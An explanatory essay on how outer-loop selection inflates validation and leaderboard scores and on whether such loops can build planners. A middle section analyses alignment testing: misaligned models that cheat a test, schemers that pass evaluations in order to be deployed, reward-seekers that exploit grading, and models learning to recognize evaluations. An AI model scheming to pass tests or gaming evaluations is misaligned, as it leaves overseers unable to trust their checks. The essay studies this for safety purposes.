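| Best of 20 prompts | 4.3 bits | 5.5 points |
| Best of 100 configurations | 6.6 bits | 6.8 points |
| Adaptive search over ten settings | 40 bits | 17 points |
| 100 adaptive trials, each only compared with the best so far | 100 bits | 26 points |
| 100 adaptive trials using full scores | 897 bits | 79 points |

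An adaptive search can overfit more than best-of-*N* with the same number of scores. In a contest with 500 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers came from coin flips, any entrant's true accuracy is 50%. If an entrant submits 100 random answer sheets, the best scores about 56%. The entrant can then reverse every sheet that scored below 50% and answer each question by majority vote over all 100 sheets. The sheets are now right on about 51.8% of the questions on average, but the majority vote is right on about 64%. Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind and proposed a leaderboard, the Ladder, which limits this overfitting by updating an entrant's displayed score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin.

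The bound also implies that if a search's validation score is too high by *g* on average, the search's choices must carry at least 2*ng*² nats of information about the validation set. An average overestimate of 5 points on 500 questions means at least 2.5 nats, or 3.6 bits.

### Overtuning

Inflated validation scores don't harm the choice of configuration if every candidate's score is inflated equally. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often luck leads a search to a worse configuration. They reanalysed seven collections of tuning results that recorded both validation and test performance. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the current incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent so far. It is zero unless the search has replaced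 a better configuration with a worse one.

Schneider and colleagues also divided overtuning by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent had made over the first configuration. A value of 0.1 means the search lost a tenth of the improvement it had found, and a value above 1 means it ended with a worse configuration than its first. They left out the 38.5% of searches that improved test performance by less than 0.001, because dividing by such small numbers makes the ratio unstable. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, 70% lost less than a tenth of their improvement, and about 10% ended worse than the first configuration.

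Overtuning varied widely between collections. One showed almost none, while in two others more than half the searches showed some and more than 15% lost all their progress.

One of those two collections came from a controlled experiment, which makes it possible to separate the causes. It contains 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, covering four learning algorithms, three metrics and datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows. In Schneider and colleagues' statistical model, using 5,000 rows instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Scoring each configuration on 25 splits of the data instead of one cut the odds by 38%. The odds rose as the search went on but levelled off about three-quarters of the way through. The best-of-*N* formula also predicts slow growth, since going from 100 candidates to 500 raises the bound on optimism by only 16%.

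The measured optimism was well below the bound. With a single split of 500 rows, each score came from 100 held-out rows, and the bound for 500 candidates is 17.6 points. The statistical model estimated an average gap between validation and test accuracy of about 3 points for a simple linear method and 5 points for CatBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees. With 5,000 rows, the bound is 5.6 points and the estimated gaps are 0.5 and 2.5 points. These gaps somewhat understate the optimism, because the experimenters retrained the chosen configuration on all the rows before testing it, which tends to improve its test score. Another reason the gaps are below the bound is that similar configurations make similar mistakes on the same rows, so 500 configurations offer far fewer than 500 independent chances of a lucky score.

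The results for adaptive search are more surprising, given how much optimism is possible according to the table. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimizers, which fit a statistical model to the scores so far and use it to choose the next configuration. Over 250 trials, the Bayesian optimizers had 9% and 21% higher odds of overtuning than random search, but when overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. They suggest that fitting a model smooths out some of the noise in individual scores. They also cite an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which a Bayesian optimizer's validation scores became more misleading with more trials, which could persist even with larger validation sets. Ordinary adaptive tuning therefore seems to overfit much less than it theoretically could, but the effect is not negligible.

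### Tuning on the test set

A more direct way to measure luck is to select models on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did this in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on two image and three language benchmarks, with eight network architectures on each. For every architecture they ran 30 searches, each with a new split of the data and 30 random configurations. From the 30 models trained in each search, they picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy, then compared their test accuracies.

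Choosing among 30 models applies at most 4.9 bits of selection. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, this inflated test accuracy by an average of only 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the architecture. On RTE, a much smaller benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, the inflation was 1.3 to 2.8 points. In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs with different data splits and random seeds.

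The extra accuracy on CIFAR-10 from picking configurations on the test set was luck. When Fregonara and colleagues tried the chosen configurations on a separate set of 2,000 similar images, the ones picked on the test set did no better than the ones picked on the validation set, apart from ordinary variation between runs.

Even a small inflation in scores can change a leaderboard's ranking if only some entrants benefit. When the configuration was chosen on the test set for only one architecture at a time, 18 of the 40 architectures overtook at least one other. When it was chosen on the test set for all of them, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places, and the differences within those pairs were well within the noise. The experiment covers only random search, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that adaptive methods could produce larger gaps.

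### Why searched prompts generalize

Prompts have much more capacity than a handful of hyperparameters, so a search over prompts might overfit badly. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* tested this with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. A greedy search built these texts one token at a time, trying all 49,408 tokens in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the one that gave the fewest errors. With ten classes and five tokens per class, this search scores about 2.5 million candidates.

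On CIFAR-10, the best prompts had an error rate of 2.3% on the images used for the search and 2.8% on new ones. A guarantee that treats every possible prompt as equally likely limits the error on new images to 12.8%. Weighting the prompts by a language model's probabilities instead lowers that limit to 6.3%. When some of the labels were randomly changed, accuracy fell on the search images as well as on new ones, because the prompts could not memorize the wrong labels.

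The same search overfits heavily when it has little data. With 20 images per class, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.0% on the search images and 13.8% on new ones. If that gap is typical, the reverse form of the bound shows that the search absorbed at least 8 bits about its 200 images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and therefore ten times as many texts to tune, the error rates were 15.6% and 36.7%, which implies at least 257 bits. The optimism gauge can therefore detect large amounts of selection when a search has a large capacity and enough evaluations to use it.

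Madras and colleagues looked for guarantees with similarly small datasets. Their hate-speech experiment used only 150 to 300 examples, and the search minimized a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate rather than the error rate itself. This favours prompts to which a language model assigns high probability. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a guaranteed limit of 46.8%, about four times its test error. A search for accuracy alone produced a long prompt that lists characteristics such as race and religion. Its error rate on the examples used for tuning was 8.7%, more than 5 percentage points below its test error, and its guaranteed limit was above 100%, which is uninformative. The test results were too noisy to establish which prompt was better.

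Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, ignoring minor factors, the number of examples needed for a prompt's performance to carry over to new cases grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The information bound has the same form. If *I* doubles, *n* must double to keep the limit on optimism unchanged.

### The best of 27 private models

The most public dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points to about 51.6%.

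In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best one's score. They counted 27 private models from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for vision models. Choosing the best of 27 applies at most 4.8 bits of selection. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

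Singh and colleagues' evidence on the size of the advantage was mixed. In their simulation, the best score rose with the number of versions, but the paper gives the increase as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They also ran two small tests on the site. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

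Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that the score intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so their difference was ordinary noise. It also denied favouring large companies, and said any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical response, objected that the simulation drew numbers from a normal distribution, and that the researchers' choice of spread determined the result. The response also said that the best of many versions scores highly partly because some versions are really better, and that helping developers find them is part of a benchmark's job. It attributed the rest to luck, which it said fades as new users vote. In Arena's simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

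Arena's statistical argument is sound as far as luck is concerned. The intervals for the identical copies extended about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 10 points, so two copies would differ by 11 points on average, and a difference of 17 is unremarkable. But with that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points from luck. Arena's figure of 11 points for this gain implies a standard error of about 5 points, which takes roughly four times as many votes. How much a company gains from luck therefore depends mostly on how many votes the site collects before publishing a score, and whether it keeps collecting them afterwards.

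Arena has since changed its rules to deal with this. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows private testing of multiple versions, but marks a model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after its release. Under a policy last updated in April 2026, Arena also requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. Without this, a company could publish the score of one version and sell another.

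Collecting fresh votes does not resolve the broader complaint that companies optimize for the leaderboard at the expense of general quality. If one of 27 versions wins because voters like its chatty style, new voters will probably like it too, so its lead is real and should last whether or not the model is more useful for anything else.

### What a small gap can hide

Optimism measures only the selection that depends on which validation questions were drawn. Like the information that weights hold about their training data, *I* is an average KL divergence, and its baseline is the same search run on other validation sets. Suppose one configuration in 1,024 is so much better than the rest that it wins on any set of 500 questions. A search that tries all 1,024 always returns it, which is 10 bits of selection relative to a random choice. But *I* is zero and the winner's score has no optimism,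 because the result is the same whichever questions the developers drew.

The same would be true if the winning configuration had a property nobody wanted. If planners reliably score higher, for example, they will also score higher on the test set. A small gap between validation and test scores is therefore evidence against memorizing the questions, but not against strong selection for planning, flattery or anything else that genuinely raises the score. Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* experiments illustrate this, because the proxy and gold scores could diverge even without any luck in the choice of prompts.

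Singh and colleagues found a related effect when they trained models on data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the result may not apply to its human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge. Even if the result doesn't apply to the leaderboard, the models improved on one metric without improving much elsewhere.

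A held-out set from the same source also cannot detect rules that work only for that source. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt for counting objects. "List each item in the input one by one" is useful for any list, but an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only if tomatoes come up. A prompt optimizer that keeps patching individual mistakes accumulates many such narrow rules. The prompt may still do well on held-out questions of the same kind but fail on harder or slightly different tasks. The paper's method filters out narrow rules and discourages unnecessary length. It raised accuracy on such tasks by up to 11.8 points over one existing optimizer and 16.5 over another.

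### Choosing by a test or training on it

Developers cannot directly measure some properties, such as whether a model is aligned (pursues the aims its developers intended), so they may want to use an imperfect test. They can train several models and keep one that passes, or add the test to the training objective. Both put optimization pressure on the test result, but they can have very different effects on the property itself.

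Suppose developers have a long list of training methods, of which 10% produce an aligned model. A validation test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developers pick a method at random, train a model, discard it if it fails and try again until one passes. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. Finding a model that passes takes 5.6 attempts on average, which corresponds to 2.5 bits of selection.

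Now suppose they instead penalize failure during gradient training, and a tiny change to the weights could make any misaligned model pass. Training will tend to find that change, because making the model aligned would take a much larger one. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. This outcome is plausible but not certain, because it depends on which changes gradient training finds first.

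Rejection works in this example because it does not change the models, so the test stays as accurate as it was. No type of model can become more than 5.6 times as common as it was in the original mix, much as best-of-*N* cannot multiply a probability by more than *N*. Gradient training has no such limit, since it can produce models that the original methods almost never would.

Stopping at the first model that passes also lowers the risk of selecting a misaligned one. Suppose the test gives a numerical score, and one model in 1,000 is misaligned and gets the highest possible score by cheating. If developers accept the first model above the pass mark, they have about a 0.6% chance of choosing a misaligned model. If they train 1,000 models and keep the top scorer, the chance is about 63%. Most outer loops look for the highest score rather than an adequate one, so the test protects them less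 than the rejection example suggests.

The benefit also depends on how common aligned models are and how well the test identifies them. If only 1% of methods produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. Passing seven tests of this quality would raise the odds to 128:99, or about 56%, but only if the tests' errors were independent. Tests that all rely on asking the model about its intentions would probably fail together.

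### Correlated failures and adaptive retries

The assumption that each training method works or fails independently of the others is even more doubtful. The methods come from researchers who share ideas, and the models learn from similar data. The difficulty of alignment may determine whether most methods work or almost none do.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. Some model will eventually pass either way, so developers who keep trying until one does still have only a 10% chance of getting an aligned model. However, the number of failures along the way changes the estimate. The chance that the passing model is aligned is 50% if it is the first one tried, 10% if one model failed before it, and about 1% if two did. Developers who discard failed models should therefore still count the failures as evidence about their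 methods.

Real developers learn from failures, so after a model fails, they might look at what went wrong and adjust the training method until a model passes. If the easiest adjustment hides the symptom, this outer loop can have the same effect as training on the test. By the earlier bounds, keeping one of 20 independent models makes a test-cheating model at most 20 times as likely, but using 20 pass-or-fail results to guide later attempts could in principle make it about a million times as likely. It is safer to try methods on models that nobody intends to deploy and drop the methods that do badly, without adjusting any to pass the test.

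Training on a test can also be the better choice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

(odds before the test) × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Training on the test may reduce the second factor to 1, so that passing provides no further evidence, but it may also raise the first factor. If it increased the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would do better than the 50% they get from rejection, and they would need only one training run. Rejection takes an average of 5.6 runs, which might be too many if each one costs billions of dollars.

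An increase like that is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour and its values may still be easy to change. Late in training, a capable model may instead learn to recognize the test. Which effect is larger depends on what the rest of the training objective rewards, as well as on whether there is a nearby misaligned model that passes. Ordinary training objectives already include many rough proxies for good behaviour, so developers cannot avoid training on some of them. But they can decide which tests to keep out of training, and those are the ones that remain useful as evidence.

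### Iterating against held-out evaluations

AI companies already combine the two approaches. They train a model on one set of objectives, then use separate evaluations to decide whether to release it or change the training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) analyses which motivations this process favours. In its model, a motivation gains influence over an AI's behaviour to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training and developers to preserve that motivation.

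Held-out evaluations can force an AI with unwanted motivations to either reveal them or give up reward. An AI that cares only about reward does well in training, because it does whatever the training program rewards, including exploiting mistakes in the grading. Developers can credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. If it accepts, it reveals its motivation, and they can change the training. If it refuses in order to hide its motivation, it gives up reward, which puts it at a disadvantage if the same thing happens in training.

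A schemer, in Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, is an AI that wants to be deployed because deployment would help it achieve some further goal. Schemers are harder to catch because passing the developers' inspection serves that goal, so a sufficiently capable schemer will try to pass. It may still fail if it cannot tell a test from real use, or if the developers can examine its internal workings.

Suppose 10% of candidate models have the intended motivations, 88% are reward-seekers and 2% are schemers. Suppose also that 90% of the models with the intended motivations pass an evaluation, along with 10% of the reward-seekers and all of the schemers. The table shows how the mix would change among models that pass one or two such evaluations, if the results are independent.

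| Motivation | Before testing | After one evaluation | After two evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 10% | 45% | 74% |
| Reward-seeking | 88% | 44% | 8% |
| Scheming | 2% | 10% | 18% |

Testing greatly improves the chance of getting the intended motivations, but it also makes schemers nine times as common and raises their share of the misaligned models from about 2% to about 70%. Further evaluations of the same kind would soon become counterproductive, since they would reject some of the intended models and none of the schemers, so the developers would need a different kind of evidence.

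These figures assume that developers only accept or reject models. Mallen and Shlegeris also worry about developers responding to repeated failures by training on situations that closely resemble the evaluations. The model may then acquire a separate drive to behave well in evaluations, or become better at recognizing them. They think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Either change would improve the evaluation results, even if the model's behaviour in ordinary use did not improve.

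## The argument that outer loops are too weak to build goal-directed structure

In the last example, testing made schemers more common only because some of the candidate models were schemers already. It is a separate matter whether an outer loop could produce goal-directed structure that none of its candidates had at the start. The argument that it usually can't has three premises:

1. An outer loop gets few bits of information from its scores.
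2. New goal-directed structure takes many bits to specify.
3. Nothing else in the process supplies the missing bits.

If all three premises are true, an outer loop is extremely unlikely to build goal-directed structure. They clearly hold for a sweep over chunk lengths and temperatures. They are much less certain if the search can score billions of candidates, if the search space already includes the parts of a planner, or if the candidates themselves learn.

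### Dozens of bits

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defended a version of the argument in his 2021 blog post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He was responding to a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of subjects as people can. The forecast was that developers will run an automated search that does most of the design work and produces a learning algorithm they do not understand, much as evolution produced the human brain.

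Byrnes uses "outer algorithm" for any automated search, including gradient descent, so he is objecting to slow searches, not to searches without derivatives. An algorithm that had to build a common-sense understanding of the world from scratch would probably need weeks or months for each run, perhaps more than a year. Programmers would not wait for thousands of such runs while a search edited the algorithm step by step. They would look at each result, form a hypothesis and change the code themselves. An automated search at that pace would get "only dozens of bits of information", enough to tune the hyperparameters of an algorithm that people had designed. By contrast, the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used many gigabytes of information.

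The figure is about right for runs done one at a time. One run a month for five years gives 60 scores. If each score only shows whether the latest version beats the best so far, the search gets at most 60 bits. With 100 runs at a time, the limit would be 6,000 bits. The claim therefore depends on each run being expensive as well as slow.

Rohin Shah objected in the comments that a learned learning algorithm already existed. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without having been programmed to do so. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 could combine ideas it already had, but could not keep building new ideas on top of one another without changes to its weights. Shah saw no reason why an external memory could not replace those weight changes. Either way, GPT-3's ability to learn from examples came from next-token training, which can store billions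 of bits, so it does not show that an outer loop that receives only scores could produce a learning algorithm.

### One in a billion

The same argument can start from a base rate. Suppose a proposer includes a planner in one candidate in a billion. By the *Np* bound, the probability that the best of 1,000 independent draws contains a planner is at most one in a million.

The weak point in this calculation is the figure of one in a billion, which depends on the proposer. If a language model wrote a planner into one pipeline in 10,000, the same 1,000 draws would include at least one planner 9.5% of the time.

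Adaptive search can exceed the cap even if the base rate is correct. Suppose a planner needs one module that lists actions, one that predicts their results and one that compares the predictions. A random change to the pipeline adds the next missing module one time in 1,000, so all three appear together in one candidate in a billion. If each module raises the score when it is added, a search that keeps improvements finds all three after an average of 3,000 candidates. After only 1,000 candidates, it has an 8% chance of having found them, which is 80,000 times the cap for independent draws.

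But a list of possible actions is no use until something predicts and compares their results. If the score stays flat until all three modules are in place, a search that keeps only improvements is back to odds of one in a million. The modules could still accumulate if each had some other use first. For example, a module that predicts the results of actions might raise the score by cancelling document searches that would find nothing, long before a planner used it. Whether an adaptive search can build a planner therefore depends heavily on which half-finished planners score well.

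### Searches that produced learning algorithms

One commenter complained that Byrnes had ignored research in which automated searches did design learning algorithms, and named two examples.

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for complete machine-learning algorithms built from 65 basic operations, chosen because people typically learn them by the end of high school. They deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. Each candidate was a short program with three functions. Setup prepared the memory, Predict made a prediction, and Learn ran after the program had seen the right answer. All three functions started empty.

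The search was a simple form of evolution. At each cycle, the program removed the oldest candidate from a population, picked about ten others at random, copied the best of them and usually mutated the copy. A mutation could insert or remove an instruction, change one of its arguments, or rewrite a whole function at random. The outer search used no derivatives. On small problems with labels from randomly generated neural networks, it found programs that implemented two-layer neural networks and trained them by gradient descent. On simplified image classification, it found algorithms that beat such networks, using techniques that researchers also use, such as normalizing gradients and averaging weights.

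Selection in these runs could supply far more than dozens of bits. The runs lasted five days on what were typically 100 to 1,000 processor cores, and each core got through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, for a total of between 86 billion and 4.3 trillion programs. Choosing the best of ten as a parent supplies up to 3.3 bits each time, so the upper limit for even the smallest of these runs was almost 290 billion bits, more than the 25 billion that a model with seven billion weights can store.

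The programs were tiny. With 65 operations, and assuming three memory addresses with 16 options each, an instruction holds about 18 bits and a 20-line program about 360 bits. The search needed so many trials because good programs were rare. Real and colleagues found that even for a trivial task they could be as rare as one in 10¹², and at that rate 86 billion independent draws would have only about an 8% chance of including one. Random search made too little progress on the harder tasks, while evolution could build on partial successes.

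*AutoML-Zero* is good evidence that an outer loop can design a learner from very simple parts. It is weaker evidence that an outer loop can build goal-directed structure, since an image classifier does not compare possible actions. The researchers also supplied the division into three functions, the loop that feeds in labelled examples, and tasks small enough that thousands of programs could be scored each second. A pipeline search cannot work at that scale, because testing 86 billion candidates on 500 questions each would require 43 trillion answers.

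The commenter's other example comes closer to goals. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for the loss function of an agent that learns from rewards. The agent has a neural network, *Q*, that gives each available action a number, and it usually takes the action with the highest number. In DQN, a standard method of this kind, training minimizes

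[*Q*(*s*, *a*) − (*r* + γ max *Q*ₜ(*s*′, *a*′))]².

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *r* the reward that follows, *s*′ the next state and γ a discount on later rewards. The maximum runs over the next actions *a*′, and *Q*ₜ is a copy of the network that updates less often. Minimizing this loss pulls each estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state, which is called temporal-difference (TD) learning.

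The outer search could replace this formula with any graph of up to 20 operations that passed some basic checks. It scored each formula by training agents with it on simple control problems and small grid worlds, and it evolved the formulas without using derivatives. To save time, it dropped any formula whose agents failed to balance a pole on a cart. It also kept formulas in the population when a mutation didn't change their output, because an unused part might later become useful. In roughly 72 hours on 300 processors, the search evaluated about 20,000 formulas, or about one per processor-hour.

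The search rediscovered TD learning when it started from random formulas. When it started from DQN's formula, it found two variants that outperformed DQN and worked well on Atari games, which had not been used in the search. Both variants resembled fixes that researchers had recently proposed for DQN's tendency to overestimate rewards.

### The 104-bit estimate

Byrnes was not impressed that the search rediscovered TD learning. He wrote that to run the search's best algorithm, he would first need probably thousands of lines of human-written code for the network, the rule for choosing actions, the store of past experience and the training procedure. He would then add the loss function, which by his estimate holds at most 104 bits. The search could find TD learning because the researchers had designed its language to be able to express existing algorithms.

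His estimate works out to 5.2 bits for each of the 20 operations, or about 37 options each. This may be too low. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023), which reused the search space, explains that the search has to choose the connections between positions as well as the operation for each one. If each position had 30 possible operations and two inputs, each with eight valid sources, it would hold 10.9 bits and the whole graph would hold 218. But many different graphs compute the same formula, so there are fewer distinct results than graphs, and the loss function is small by either count.

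But the 104 bits measure the size of the space that the researchers left open, not the information that the search received. Each mutation started from the best of 25 formulas, a choice that provides up to 4.6 bits. Over 20,000 mutations, that allows up to about 93,000 bits, so the search was not short of information. Byrnes is right that people did most of the design work here, but the experiment does not rule out that an outer loop could have done more of it.

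It also shows how few bits may be enough to complete a goal-directed system. The agent picks the action to which *Q* assigns the highest number. Training with the TD loss turns these numbers into estimates of future reward, so the agent pursues reward, whereas under a random loss function they mean nothing in particular and picking the highest serves no goal. DQN's formula takes up seven of the 20 positions, or about 36 bits at 5.2 bits each. An outer loop that finds such a formula completes a system that compares actions, although people wrote the rest of the system and built it to pursue reward.

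Byrnes wrote in 2021 that, as far as he knew, no automated search for learning algorithms had produced state-of-the-art results. In 2025, Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a search that found a learning rule that outperformed the existing human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. In this rule, a second neural network sets the targets that an agent's policy and predictions are trained to match. The search adjusted this second network with gradients, by computing how a small change in its weights would affect the rewards agents earned after training on its targets. DiscoRL is therefore a case of gradient training, and its success is little evidence of what a search can do with scores alone.

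| Search | What the designers supplied | What the search produced | Derivatives in the outer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues | Basic operations, three empty functions, small tasks | A complete learning algorithm | No |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | A reward-seeking agent and its training procedure | A loss function | No |
| DiscoRL | An agent, its types of prediction, a network to set targets | The weights of that network | Yes |

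Most automated design leaves much less to the search than any of these. Real and colleagues cite several comparisons in which advanced methods for choosing a neural network's architecture were often only slightly better than random search. They attribute this to search spaces that experts had already filled with good designs.

### How long is a planner?

The premise that goal-directed structure takes many bits is also doubtful because a basic planner can be a very short program. The forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* even claims that, if computing time doesn't matter, explicit search for a simple objective is always the shortest program that solves a problem.

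The longest part of a planner is usually the one that predicts the results of actions. It needs knowledge of the world, which no outer loop could write into a pipeline using a few hundred scores. In a modern pipeline, however, the predictor may be a language model that the developers rent. Suppose the search space has four on/off options: ask the model for several possible actions, ask it to predict their results, score those predictions, and act on the highest score. The full planner needs all four, so it is one of 16 combinations and takes four bits to select. Twenty random draws include it 72% of the time. With parts like these, specifying a searcher in the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues would take only four bits.

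Byrnes's example is a much larger system, which runs on reinforcement learning and tree search (looking ahead through branching sequences of moves) and generates its own rewards, all inside a black box, so that its developers never realize it. He thinks that this takes "an awful lot of bits", more than a slow outer loop can provide. The claim is plausible, but the example needs so many bits because the search has to invent every part and express it in an opaque form. Elsewhere in the post he describes learning algorithms as fairly simple, since they rest on a few general principles, and gives this as a reason to expect people to design them. If he is right about their simplicity, an automated search would not need a vast number of bits to specify one.

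A commenter on a draft of Byrnes's post, whose comment also appears under the published version, predicted that reinforcement learning will shape the large-scale layout of networks, much as evolution laid out the hundreds of regions in the human brain, and will eventually shape how networks change their own weights. In that exchange, Byrnes guessed that specifying the connections between such regions would take hundreds or low thousands of bits, not millions, and thought that some of those bits could come from an automated search over architectures. An outer loop with thousands of informative trials could in principle supply that many bits, although Byrnes would still regard the resulting algorithm as mainly a human design.

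A short planner can still take a lot of computation to run. With ten actions at each step, looking six steps ahead means comparing a million sequences. The forum post on inner search argues that gradient descent has little tendency to favour such programs. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed budget of time and memory, so computation spent comparing options is unavailable for producing a better direct response. Human programmers favour short programs because they are easier to write, and evolution favours them because a genome has limited room. Outer loops over pipelines probably resemble human programmers here, since they choose among configurations that take few bits to describe. If the validation metric counts only accuracy, it does not penalize the million comparisons. Drexler's proposal for bounded services recommends a metric that also penalizes computing time,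 which would remove many planners.

The post counts a program as searching only if it evaluates many candidates before returning one. John Wentworth, who disagrees with the post's conclusion, counts any general problem-solving method as search. People rarely compare more than a few dozen options and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, so they search in Wentworth's sense but hardly at all in the post's. AlphaZero, which plays board games, examines tens of thousands of positions before each move. According to the post, AlphaStar very likely doesn't search this way, even though StarCraft is a complex strategy game. A validation score that rewards good strategy could therefore favour either type of system.

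Estimates also differ on how efficiently an automatically designed planner would run. Byrnes expects it to be several orders of magnitude slower, because a neural network that had to invent tree search or list sorting would have to imitate them with matrix multiplication. One commenter expected the slowdown to be much less than tenfold if designers chose a suitable architecture. Because progress in learning to learn has been weak, the same commenter raised their estimate of the computation needed for a fully automated approach from about 10²⁸ to 10³³ operations, but did not rule the approach out. An outer loop that switches on a planner from a software library avoids the slowdown Byrnes describes, since programmers have already written the planner as efficient code.

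A planner assembled this way would at least be visible. Developers can read a configuration and see that all four options are on, whereas they may not recognize a planner inside a network's weights. But developers who can see the mechanism may still not know what it will do. The post on inner search gives the example of the 3*n* + 1 procedure, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. The rule is easy to understand, yet the sequences it produces are extremely hard to predict.

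### Evolution as an outer loop

Evolution is the standard counterexample to this argument. Natural selection uses no derivatives and receives very crude scores, yet it produced brains that plan. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, treats this as proof that an automated process can create general intelligence. He wants researchers to develop algorithms that learn architectures, learning rules and training environments together, and thinks this path is somewhat more likely than manual design to reach general AI first. He concedes that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation".

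Population genetics gives a rough idea of how fast selection accumulates information. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post that brings together classic results, derives the cost of spreading one favourable gene variant. Suppose carriers have 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others, where *s* is small. When a fraction *p* of the population carries the variant, average growth is about *s*(1 − *p*) below what it would be if everyone did, and *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation. Dividing the shortfall by the rise leaves 1/*p*, so the total shortfall from the starting fraction *p*₀ to 1 is

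∫ *dp*/*p* = −ln *p*₀.

The advantage *s* cancels out because a stronger advantage uses more bits per generation but spreads in fewer generations. For a new mutation among 10,000 individuals with two copies of each gene, *p*₀ is 1 in 20,000 and the total is 14.3 bits, which is also the max-divergence of picking the best of 20,000 candidates without ties.

J. B. S. Haldane, who worked out this cost in 1957, estimated that a species could afford about one such replacement every 300 generations. At that rate, the roughly 300,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lines separated would allow 1,000 replacements, or about 14,000 bits. Biologists have long disputed his assumptions, partly because selection can act on many genes at once. The blog post also gives an approximate ceiling of

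½ log₂(1 + *N*ₑ*V*) bits per generation,

where *N*ₑ is the effective size of the population and *V* is the variance in the logarithm of fitness. With *N*ₑ = 10,000 and *V* = 0.01, the ceiling is 3.3 bits per generation, or about a million bits over the same period. Much of that capacity goes into removing harmful mutations.

A million bits is far less than next-token training can store. But evolution has had much more time than any engineering project. Over 500 million generations, the two rates would give between 24 million and 1.7 billion bits. Slow selection can therefore accumulate a lot of information if it has enough time.

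Even so, the genome holds much less information than a brain appears to. Byrnes notes that the human genome is under a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells). At one bit per synapse, the brain would hold over 12,000 times as much as the genome. He later accepted a correction that synapse count is a very uncertain guide to stored information, but he still thinks people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives. On this account, evolution supplied a learning algorithm and a system of rewards. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write for training a model, and a lifetime of learning to the training itself.

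This undermines the premise that nothing else supplies the missing bits. If an outer loop can specify a learner that will become a planner, it does not have to specify the planner in detail.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain making only two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. For most of history, nearly everything animals learned was lost when they died, but human culture let some of it survive. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning passed to the next, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He assumes that a brain update is no more informative than a step of evolution, which he considers conservative.

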